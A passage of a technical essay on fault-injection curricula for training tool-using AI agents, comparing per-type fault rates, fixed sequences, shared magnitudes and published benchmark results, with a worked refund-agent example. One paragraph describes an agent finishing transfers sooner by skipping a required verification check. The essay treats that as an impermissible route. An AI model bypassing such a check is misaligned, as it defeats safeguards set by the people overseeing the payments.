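A defender of range widening could object that refusals have countable features. A service can deny one tool or five. Renewing an expired credential may take one step or ten. A payment limit can be $100 or $50.

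Counting denied tools measures severity only if the developer counts the routes to the goal that the denials close, since denying a tool the task doesn't need changes nothing. Suppose four permitted routes lead to the goal, and the agent tries them in random order, then stops and reports after two refusals.

| Routes refused | Tasks finished | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
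| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 83% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% |

Success never rises as the number of refused routes increases from zero to three, so that number is a usable parameter, though its steps are coarse. The fourth refusal changes the correct response from searching to stopping, and success jumps back to 100 percent in the last column. The range therefore has to end while one permitted route remains. The refund shop has no range because it has only one payment service.

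Credential renewal is a better candidate. If the agent may renew an expired login itself, the fault is solvable, and the renewal procedure can grow one step at a time. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes a five-step renewal 77 percent of the time and a ten-step one 60 percent. But the number of steps mostly measures whether the agent can follow a long procedure, and it applies only to logins the agent has the right to renew. If renewal needs a manager's approval, the agent should ask for it, and extra steps don't make asking harder.

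A payment limit either allows or blocks any single refund. The refund for the $80 lamp goes through at a limit of $80 and fails at $79. Across many refunds, lowering the limit gradually raises the share that fail. If refund amounts are spread evenly from $10 to $110, each dollar the limit drops below $110 makes the service refuse another 1% of refunds, so it refuses half of them at a limit of $60. The limit controls how often refusals occur, which a developer can vary for any fault type.

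The share of refusals that leave no permitted route also can't be used to order severity, because raising it makes training harder for an agent that is good at searching and easier for one that is good at stopping. Giving solvable and unsolvable refusals equal shares, as AgentAbstain's pairs do, avoids having to decide whether a higher or lower share is more severe.

### Missing tools and renamed parameters

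A missing tool resembles a refusal in that the agent should use a permitted substitute if one exists, and otherwise stop and report. The number of missing substitutes is therefore a usable severity parameter until none remain. Unlike a refusal, which appears only after a call, a missing tool can be visible in the tool list before the agent acts. Models passed on average 67 percent of AgentAbstain's pairs when the tools were visibly inadequate, and about 56 percent when a necessary tool failed during the run. In the first case, pass rates ranged from 38.0 percent for GPT-4o to 96.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

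The missing tool may also be a safeguard, such as the verifier in the $500 transfers. The payment tool still works, so an agent can finish sooner by skipping the check, which makes the task look easier. Counting missing tools would rank this more dangerous setting as harder, but a score based on finishing would not. The permitted-route test handles this case correctly, because a transfer without the required check is not a permitted route.

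A renamed parameter is different because the correct response stays the same as long as the agent can discover the new name. If `issue_payment` now expects `refund_total` instead of `amount`, the agent should read the error, look up the current name and call again. A curriculum could therefore widen the number of renamed parameters if each error message identifies only one wrong name, since each additional name then requires another call. If a single lookup shows all the current names, five renamed parameters are little harder than one. A renamed parameter barely lowered recovery in Kraishan's trials, so a curriculum may gain little from widening this number far. If neither the error nor the tool's description gives the new name, the agent can only guess, and the correct response is again to stop and report.

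## Building a curriculum when fault types cannot be ranked

A permission error cannot be made more or less severe, but it can occur more or less often, as can every other fault type. A developer can therefore give each type its own rate, start all the rates at zero, and raise a type's rate whenever the agent handles that type. Nobody has to decide whether a timeout is worse than a refusal, because the algorithm never compares them. ADR did the same in robotics, using separate ranges for friction and cube size without ranking them.

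### One rate for each fault type

Let there be $K$ fault types, and let $f_k$ be the expected number of faults of type $k$ in a run. Each type has a range from zero to an upper edge $\phi_k$, which also starts at zero. Ordinary episodes draw every rate independently:

$$f_k \sim U(0, \phi_k), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

A boundary test fixes one fault type's rate at the edge of its range and samples the other types' rates as usual. The four conditions for range widening now have to hold only within each type. For example, adding timeouts must not make the task easier at any point in training, but timeouts don't have to be ranked against refusals.

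The drawback is that every fault type needs a separate boundary test. ADR collected 240 scores per decision and used half of all episodes for tests. With those settings and one edge per type, moving every edge by one step takes about 480 episodes per type, which is 2,400 for five types and about 10,600 for the 22 kinds of disturbance in AgentRobustBench. Cutting the number of runs is risky. *ReliabilityBench* tested fault types one at a time, and its 80 runs per type were too few to tell them apart.

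The developer also has to decide what counts as one type. Treating timeouts on `read_order` and `issue_payment` as two types gives timeouts two rates and roughly twice the exposure. It is reasonable to split a type when the correct response differs. These two timeouts should have separate rates because the agent can simply repeat a timed-out lookup but needs to check whether a timed-out payment went through before retrying it.

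Each type's test result also depends on the fault rates of the other types. Suppose there are five types, the agent recovers from any fault 80 percent of the time, and every range runs from zero to one expected fault per run. With timeouts fixed at one expected fault per run and no other faults, the agent succeeds 82 percent of the time. When the rates of the other four types are drawn from their ranges, it succeeds 55 percent of the time. If the threshold for widening is 70 percent, timeouts pass only when tested alone, although the agent handles them equally well in both cases. A type that the agent handles badly therefore delays widening for all the others.

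A developer can remove most of this dependence by comparing each test with control runs of the same tasks without the fault being tested.

### NoisyAgent

Chen, Cai and colleagues built their May 2026 training method, NoisyAgent, around such a comparison, between clean and disturbed attempts at the same task:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{T}_{\text{clean}}}\big[\mathbf{1}(r(\tau)=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{T}_{\text{noise}}}\big[\mathbf{1}(r(\tau)=1)\big].$$

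Here $\tau$ is one attempt, and $r(\tau) = 1$ means it completed the task. Whenever $\Delta$ falls below 0.05, the schedule makes the disturbances harder and raises their share of attempts, to a maximum of 50 percent.

The schedule increases difficulty differently for simulated users and for tools. Simulated users can be ambiguous, inconsistent or long-winded, and the schedule makes this behaviour more severe. Tools can return errors, truncated output, misleading information or needless detail, and the schedule makes these faults only more frequent. Because only the user side has a severity scale, the method does not require deciding whether a truncated output is worse than a misleading one.

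It is less clear whether each kind of disturbance has its own rate. The method section describes measuring the gap for a noise type and raising "that noise type", which would mean one rate per type, but the configuration details give a single proportion for all disturbed attempts.

This kind of reinforcement learning credits an attempt according to how much better it did than other attempts at the same task, so mixing clean and disturbed attempts can reduce the credit for recovering from a disturbance. Suppose clean attempts succeed 60 percent of the time and an equal number of disturbed ones succeed 20 percent of the time. When the two groups are pooled, a success under disturbance is 1.2 standard deviations above the average. Chen, Cai and colleagues compare disturbed attempts only with one another, which puts the same success 2.0 standard deviations above the average and gives the agent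 more credit for recovering.

The gap between success rates with working and faulty tools can also mislead when an agent is weak. In *Bench2Robust* tests by Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, a four-billion-parameter model solved 21.1 percent of telecom tasks with working tools and 19.3 percent when 40 percent of calls went wrong. That 1.8-point gap would pass a 0.05 threshold, although the model fails about four tasks in five. On retail tasks, the same model fell from 56.1 to 15.8 percent. A schedule based on the gap therefore also needs a minimum success rate on clean runs.

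On the noisy benchmark, an eight-billion-parameter model trained with NoisyAgent scored 1.25 to 5.5 points higher, depending on the domain, than one trained with the same learning algorithm but without disturbances. On the ordinary benchmark, it led by 0.5 to 2.5 points. Chen, Cai and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using Qwen3-8B on only the food delivery domain. The figures are average success in percent.

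| Version | Noisy benchmark | Ordinary benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50 | 22.25 |
| Fixed difficulty, no schedule | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| No disturbances in training | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Disturbances in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| No training | 11.75 | 13.75 |

Without the clean attempts, success on the noisy benchmark falls by more than 8 points, to little more than the untrained model's score. The schedule matters much less, if at all. The scores are consistent with 100 tasks run four times each, so the 1.5-point gap between the top two rows would be about six runs out of 400, or roughly half a standard error.

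The experiment compares rising difficulty with fixed difficulty for user and tool disturbances together, and no version introduces one fault type before another. Even a reliable gain of 1.5 points would therefore provide very little evidence about ordering, and it wouldn't show developers whether timeouts should come before refusals.

### Unlocking types in a fixed sequence

The simplest alternative to separate rates is an ordered list of fault types. The agent practises the first type until it passes a test, then practises the next type as well. This requires only one test at a time, but it assumes that the order suits the agent and will still suit it as training continues.

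Chen, Nguyen and colleagues used a sequence of this kind, ordered by the response the agent has to make. The fourth column gives the percentage of runs in which retrying can work, the agent must switch tools, or no path remains.

| Phase | Focus | Most random faults per run | Retry / switch / no path | Training moves on when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrying | 2 | 100 / 0 / 0 | Average reward stays above 0.25 for three iterations |
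| 2 | Finding alternatives | 2 | 80 / 20 / 0 | Agent switches tools in over 25% of cases and passes over 25% of tasks |
| 3 | Switching | 5 | 60 / 40 / 0 | Same as phase 2 |
| 4 | No path left | 5 | 40 / 50 / 10 | Agent hands over more than half of the impossible cases, in short runs, without getting worse elsewhere |
| 5 | Mixture | 5 | 30 / 45 / 25 | Training stops if the agent hands over too often |

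This sequence uses all nine fault types from the first phase onward, so it doesn't depend on ranking them. There is a fair argument for its order, since an agent that never retries can't discover that a tool is blocked, but no other order was tested. After training, the model passed 26.4 percent of held-out tasks with faults, up from 20.1 percent. The gain can't be credited to the sequence, because there was only one training run and the agent's prompt during training also included notes on which tools usually recover from which errors.

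The same study shows how a ranking of fault types can go out of date. The table gives each type's pass rate in percent before any intervention and after training with the notes still in the prompt.

| Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | 6.2 | 34.8 |
| Malformed response | 11.5 | 37.8 |
| Timeout | 12.4 | 38.1 |
| Authentication error | 13.5 | 36.1 |
| Changed parameters | 14.9 | 40.0 |
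| Rate limit | 15.2 | 40.5 |
| Partial data | 20.6 | 33.6 |
| Outdated values | 28.9 | 37.0 |
| Wrong values | 33.8 | 39.8 |

The order of difficulty only partly survives training. Partial data goes from the third easiest fault type to the hardest, and 14 of the 36 pairs change order. Chance may explain some of these swaps, because all nine types lie within 7 points of one another after training, compared with 28 before. Runs also contain several faults, which blurs the differences between types. Still, this is the most direct evidence available on whether an order survives training, because the results come from the same model before and after practice on the faults being ranked.

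A severity ranking from one set of tasks may not hold for another. *AgentPerturb* (2026) altered what agents read on two benchmarks and compared the damage across five models. On one benchmark, altering written procedures did the most damage, and redundant information was the most damaging kind of alteration. On the other, missing information in the user's messages did the most damage.

Ordering the stages of a curriculum makes more sense when they differ in quantity. *BuggyMLE* (2026) trains a nine-billion-parameter model to repair machine-learning code containing automatically inserted bugs. Its easy stage has 1 to 5 separate faulty edits, its medium stage 10 to 12, and its hard stage 30 to 34. The trained agent found and changed most of the files that contained bugs, while a version trained only by imitation did so for fewer than half. That comparison measures the effect of reinforcement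 learning as a whole, not the staging, but the order is easy to justify because fixing 30 bugs takes more work than fixing 5. The same reasoning can't rank refusals against timeouts, because neither includes the other.

### One magnitude for every type

When fault types can't be ranked, a developer can use a single strength setting for all of them. A similar approach exists in image recognition, where engineers distort training images so that a network learns to recognise objects anyway. Earlier methods searched for the best probability and strength of each distortion, which meant more than thirty settings. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) reduced these to two, $N$ and $M$. For every image, the method picks $N$ operations at random from a list of 14, such as rotating, shearing or changing the contrast, and applies them all at the same strength $M$. Each operation's strength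 runs from 0 to a maximum of 10.

In earlier searches, the best strength for each operation had followed a similar path during training, which suggested that a single magnitude $M$ could replace them all. The shared-magnitude method matched or beat more elaborate ones on most image classification tests, and tuning each strength separately improved results only slightly. The best value of $M$ changed with the size of the network and of the training set, so it still has to be adjusted for each model.

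The method is easier to apply to images than to tools for two reasons. Image operations leave the correct answer unchanged, since a rotated cat is still a cat, but a permanent refusal and a timeout need different answers. A rotation can also be made stronger by increasing its angle, and a refusal has no comparable setting. For tools, the shared magnitude therefore has to be a fault rate. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses such a rate to test systems, though not to train them. A single intensity from 0 to 0.5 applies at each tool step and governs seven fault classes, from timeouts to contradictory evidence. The paper tests wrong but plausible outputs separately.

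When fault types share one rate, the type the agent handles worst limits how fast that rate can rise in training. Suppose five types share $f$ faults per run equally, and the agent always recovers from four of them and never from the fifth. It then succeeds in about $e^{-f/5}$ of its runs. If widening stops when success falls to 75 percent, it stops at 1.4 faults per run, or 0.29 of each type. With separate rates and controls, the fifth type's rate would stop at 0.29 while the other four kept rising. The shared rate needs one test instead of five, so a developer with a small budget may still prefer it.

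### Training on an even mixture

A developer can also drop the schedule. Zhou and colleagues did this in ToolRL-DR, which trains on an even mix of 16 text disturbances. They left out runtime errors to test whether the training would carry over to those errors. One version of the model was trained only on disturbed examples, and another on about half clean examples.

| Three-billion-parameter model | No fault | Runtime errors | Gap |
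|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 |
| Trained on clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 |
| Trained on disturbed examples | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 |
| Trained on half clean, half disturbed | 65.8% | 42.6% | 23.2 |

Training on disturbed examples closed 8.4 points, about 27 percent, of the 31.5-point gap on errors the model had not seen in training. This somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because training on clean examples had widened the gap. The gap is almost the same as it was before any reinforcement learning, and success under runtime errors is about 4 points higher.

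The model trained on clean examples failed 808 of 1,194 runtime-error cases, and in 380 of those failures it made no further call. Training on disturbed examples cut the failures to 702 and those without a further call to about 240, while failures with a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to more persistent retrying, which fits these counts. Persistence helps on AgentRobustBench because the benchmark rewards retrying after every runtime error, but it would hurt the refund agent after a final 403.

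Clean examples made no visible difference here but made the largest difference in NoisyAgent, which may be because the tasks differ. Zhou and colleagues trained on fixed examples in which the right call was always available, while NoisyAgent's disturbances can derail a long interaction before the agent has learned to finish it.

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, train models on errors by imitation. They cut recorded runs at the point of failure and had GPT-5 write the rest, including the recovery, which produced more than 50,000 examples. The errors follow a published list of seven classes, most of them the agent's own mistakes, such as inventing a tool, an argument or a tool's output. The paper describes no schedule or order for introducing the errors. A twelve-billion-parameter model recovered from 23.8 percent of failures before training, 61.4 percent after it,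 and 89.7 percent when software also looked up a similar past failure and its remedy during the run. GPT-5 simulated the tools and graded the results.

Order probably matters less in imitation learning than in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent has to recover successfully before it can be rewarded for doing so, and easy faults make that more likely. In imitation learning, the teacher supplies the recovery however hard the fault is. The notes that Chen, Nguyen and colleagues put in the agent's prompt served a similar purpose, since their untrained model usually recovered too seldom to learn from its own attempts.

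### Letting the agent's results choose the next fault

Two further methods replace the developer's list with measurements. The simpler one trains most on the types where the agent's success is changing fastest. If $S_k$ is the success rate on type $k$, the learning progress is

$$\text{LP}_k = \big|S_k^{\text{recent}} - S_k^{\text{earlier}}\big|,$$

and the injector picks types in proportion to it. Mastered faults and impossible ones both show no progress, so the method avoids wasting time on either. Because the formula ignores the sign, a type that the agent is forgetting comes back into training. It needs no order, but it does need precise measurements. With 100 runs in each window and success near 50 percent, a type on which nothing has changed will show an average "progress" of between 5 and 6 points from chance alone. A type the agent hasn't begun to learn looks the same as an impossible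 one, so every type needs a minimum share of the runs.

The other method measures how far apart two tasks are for the current policy. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning using Optimal Transport via Gradual Domain Adaptation*, call theirs GRADIENT. The developer supplies an easy starting mixture of tasks and a target mixture. The algorithm computes intermediate mixtures along the shortest path between them and moves to the next one when the agent's reward passes a threshold. "Shortest" depends on a distance between tasks. For states $s_i$ and $s_j$ in tasks $c_i$ and $c_j$, it is

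$$d^{\pi}_{c_i,c_j}(s_i, s_j) = \big|R^{\pi}_{s_i,c_i} - R^{\pi}_{s_j,c_j}\big| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P^{\pi}_{s_i,c_i}, P^{\pi}_{s_j,c_j}\big).$$

$R^\pi$ is the expected reward under the current policy, $P^\pi$ is the distribution of states it reaches next, $W_d$ is the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other, and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. Averaging over starting states gives the distance between the tasks. Two tasks are close if the policy earns similar rewards and reaches similar states in both.

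This distance is hard to compute exactly, so in one experiment Huang and colleagues used the difference in expected reward, $|J^\pi(c_1) - J^\pi(c_2)|$. For tool faults, that would be the difference in success rates. Suppose the refund agent succeeds 90 percent of the time with working tools, 80 percent with malformed records, 65 percent with timeouts, and 40 percent with either wrong prices or refusals. On the way from working tools to wrong prices, malformed records are a fifth of the way along and timeouts are halfway. The simplified distance orders the faults by success rate, which amounts to re-sorting them at every stage. It also gives a distance of zero between wrong prices and refusals, which the full distance would separate because they need entirely different responses.

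The method comes with a proof that moving to the next stage reduces reward by only a limited amount, but the proof assumes that tasks differ only in their starting state. Tool faults change what happens after the agent acts, so the proof doesn't cover them.

The GRADIENT experiments offer some evidence on unordered training, although they used mazes and simulated robots. In the maze, an agent that trained only on the target tasks learned nothing. GRADIENT learned fastest, and sampling all starting positions uniformly beat gradually blending the easy and target mixtures. In a task where a robot arm pushes a box, uniform sampling learned a little more slowly than the curriculum methods, but finished ahead of one based on learning progress. Uniform sampling is therefore a serious alternative to a curriculum and can beat a badly chosen one.

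### Ordered against unordered

No published experiment on tool-using agents appears to compare a severity-ordered fault curriculum with an unordered one. Such an experiment would train the same model on the same fault types and the same total number of faults, once in order of difficulty, once in reverse, and once with every type present from the start. A fourth run that sets a separate rate for each type would test the alternative recommended here.

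The computing time required may explain why nobody has run this experiment. A NoisyAgent training run for the smaller model took three to five days on 32 graphics processors, so four schedules with three repeats each would occupy that hardware for 36 to 60 days. The evaluation would also need about 5,700 test runs per version to distinguish 20.0 from 21.5 percent at two standard errors, compared with about 400 in the NoisyAgent ablation. Using a three-billion-parameter model and short tasks would greatly reduce the computing time.

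Until someone tests whether ordering the fault types helps, giving each type its own rate is the safer choice, because it doesn't rely on an order that may be wrong. If an order turns out to help, a developer can add it by holding some rates at zero for longer.

### A curriculum for the refund agent

Each of the refund agent's five faults affects a single call, so a fault's rate is the share of runs that contain it. The wrong price has a second parameter, the size of the error, because large errors are a better starting point than subtle ones.

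| Fault | Parameter | Start | Direction | Step | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment timeout | Share of runs | 0% | Up | 5 points | The customer receives $80 exactly once |
| Malformed order record | Share of runs | 0% | Up | 5 points | The agent finds the price in the original charge and refunds $80 |
| Wrong price | Share of runs | 0% | Up | 5 points | The agent refunds $80, not the false price |
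| Wrong price | Smallest error | 400% | Down | Halve | Same |
| Partial ledger write | Share of runs | 0% | Up | 5 points | Each ledger entry appears exactly once |
| Payment refused | Share of runs | 0% | Up | 5 points | The agent pays through a second permitted service if there is one, and otherwise hands the case over and tells the customer that no money has gone out |

In every row, the email to the customer must also be true. The criteria differ because each fault type has its own correct response. They match the remedies Vuddanti and colleagues list for runtime errors, such as retrying after a timeout and reporting a 403 without retrying.

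Some features stay in fixed proportions because neither version is reliably harder. The payment has already gone through in half of the timeouts, and a second payment service is available in half of the refusals.

Half of all training runs have working tools, following the NoisyAgent ablation. In the other half, the injector draws each fault independently at its own rate, capped at 30 percent. If two faults land on the same call, it applies one of them at random. With all five rates at the cap, training averages about 0.66 faults per run, close to the 0.7 that a five-call run would have at the error rate Dong and colleagues logged on public benchmarks. A small model may need a lower cap, since the small model in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* learned more slowly at roughly 0.9 faults per run.

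For each test, the injector puts the fault into all of 200 runs and switches the other faults off. One set of 200 clean runs serves as the control for every type. Let $c$ be clean success, $s_k$ success with fault $k$ always present, and $g_k = c - s_k$ the gap. At a share $p_k$, the fault then costs

$$p_k \, g_k$$

in average success. Testing with the fault always present is much cheaper than testing at the actual share. With 200 runs on each side, the standard error of $g_k$ is about 4 points, so the cost at a share of 10 percent is accurate to about 0.4 points. Measuring that cost directly to the same accuracy would take about 13,000 runs on each side. These test runs should stay out of the training data, because they would expose the agent to far more faults than the chosen rates allow.

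The update rule raises a fault type's share by 5 points if the loss at the higher share would be at most 5 points, lowers it by 5 if the loss at the present share exceeds 5 points, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The rule halves the smallest price error when the gap at that size is 20 points or less, then keeps the share for wrong prices unchanged for one round. No share rises while clean success is below 70 percent.

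Here are three rounds with invented results. Clean success is 90 percent in every round, and each cell gives the gap in percentage points and the new share.

| Round | Timeout | Malformed record | Wrong price | Partial write | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36, to 5% | 18, to 5% | 24, to 5% | 60, to 5% | 50, to 5% |
| 2 | 30, to 10% | 10, to 10% | 20, stays at 5%, errors from 200% | 58, stays at 5% | 46, to 10% |
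| 3 | 24, to 15% | 8, to 15% | 28, to 10% | 50, to 10% | 52, back to 5% |

In the first round every fault enters training, including the partial write, which the agent handles correctly only 30 percent of the time. Each fault has a 5 percent share, so even one that the agent never handles lowers overall success by less than 5 points. In the second round the partial write stays at 5 percent, because at 10 percent its 58-point gap would lower overall success by 5.8 points. The wrong-price fault moves to subtler errors, which widens its gap from 20 to 28 points.

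In the third round, the agent gets worse at handling refusals. Practice on timeouts has made it more persistent, so it now keeps trying after a 403, and the gap rises from 46 to 52 points. At a share of 10 percent the loss is 5.2 points, so the share drops to 5 percent. A fixed list that had already marked refusals as complete would have missed this decline.

Testing each fault alone can't show whether faults make one another harder, so every round ends with 200 runs in which all five faults occur at their new shares. If the faults act independently, the expected success rate, based on the gaps from round 3, is about 76 percent, with a standard error of 3 points. At 74 percent, the curriculum can continue. At 65 percent, the developer should hold all five shares and read the runs that contained two faults, such as a wrong price followed by a partial ledger write, where the agent may be repairing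 the ledger with the wrong amount. Each round takes 1,400 test runs in total.
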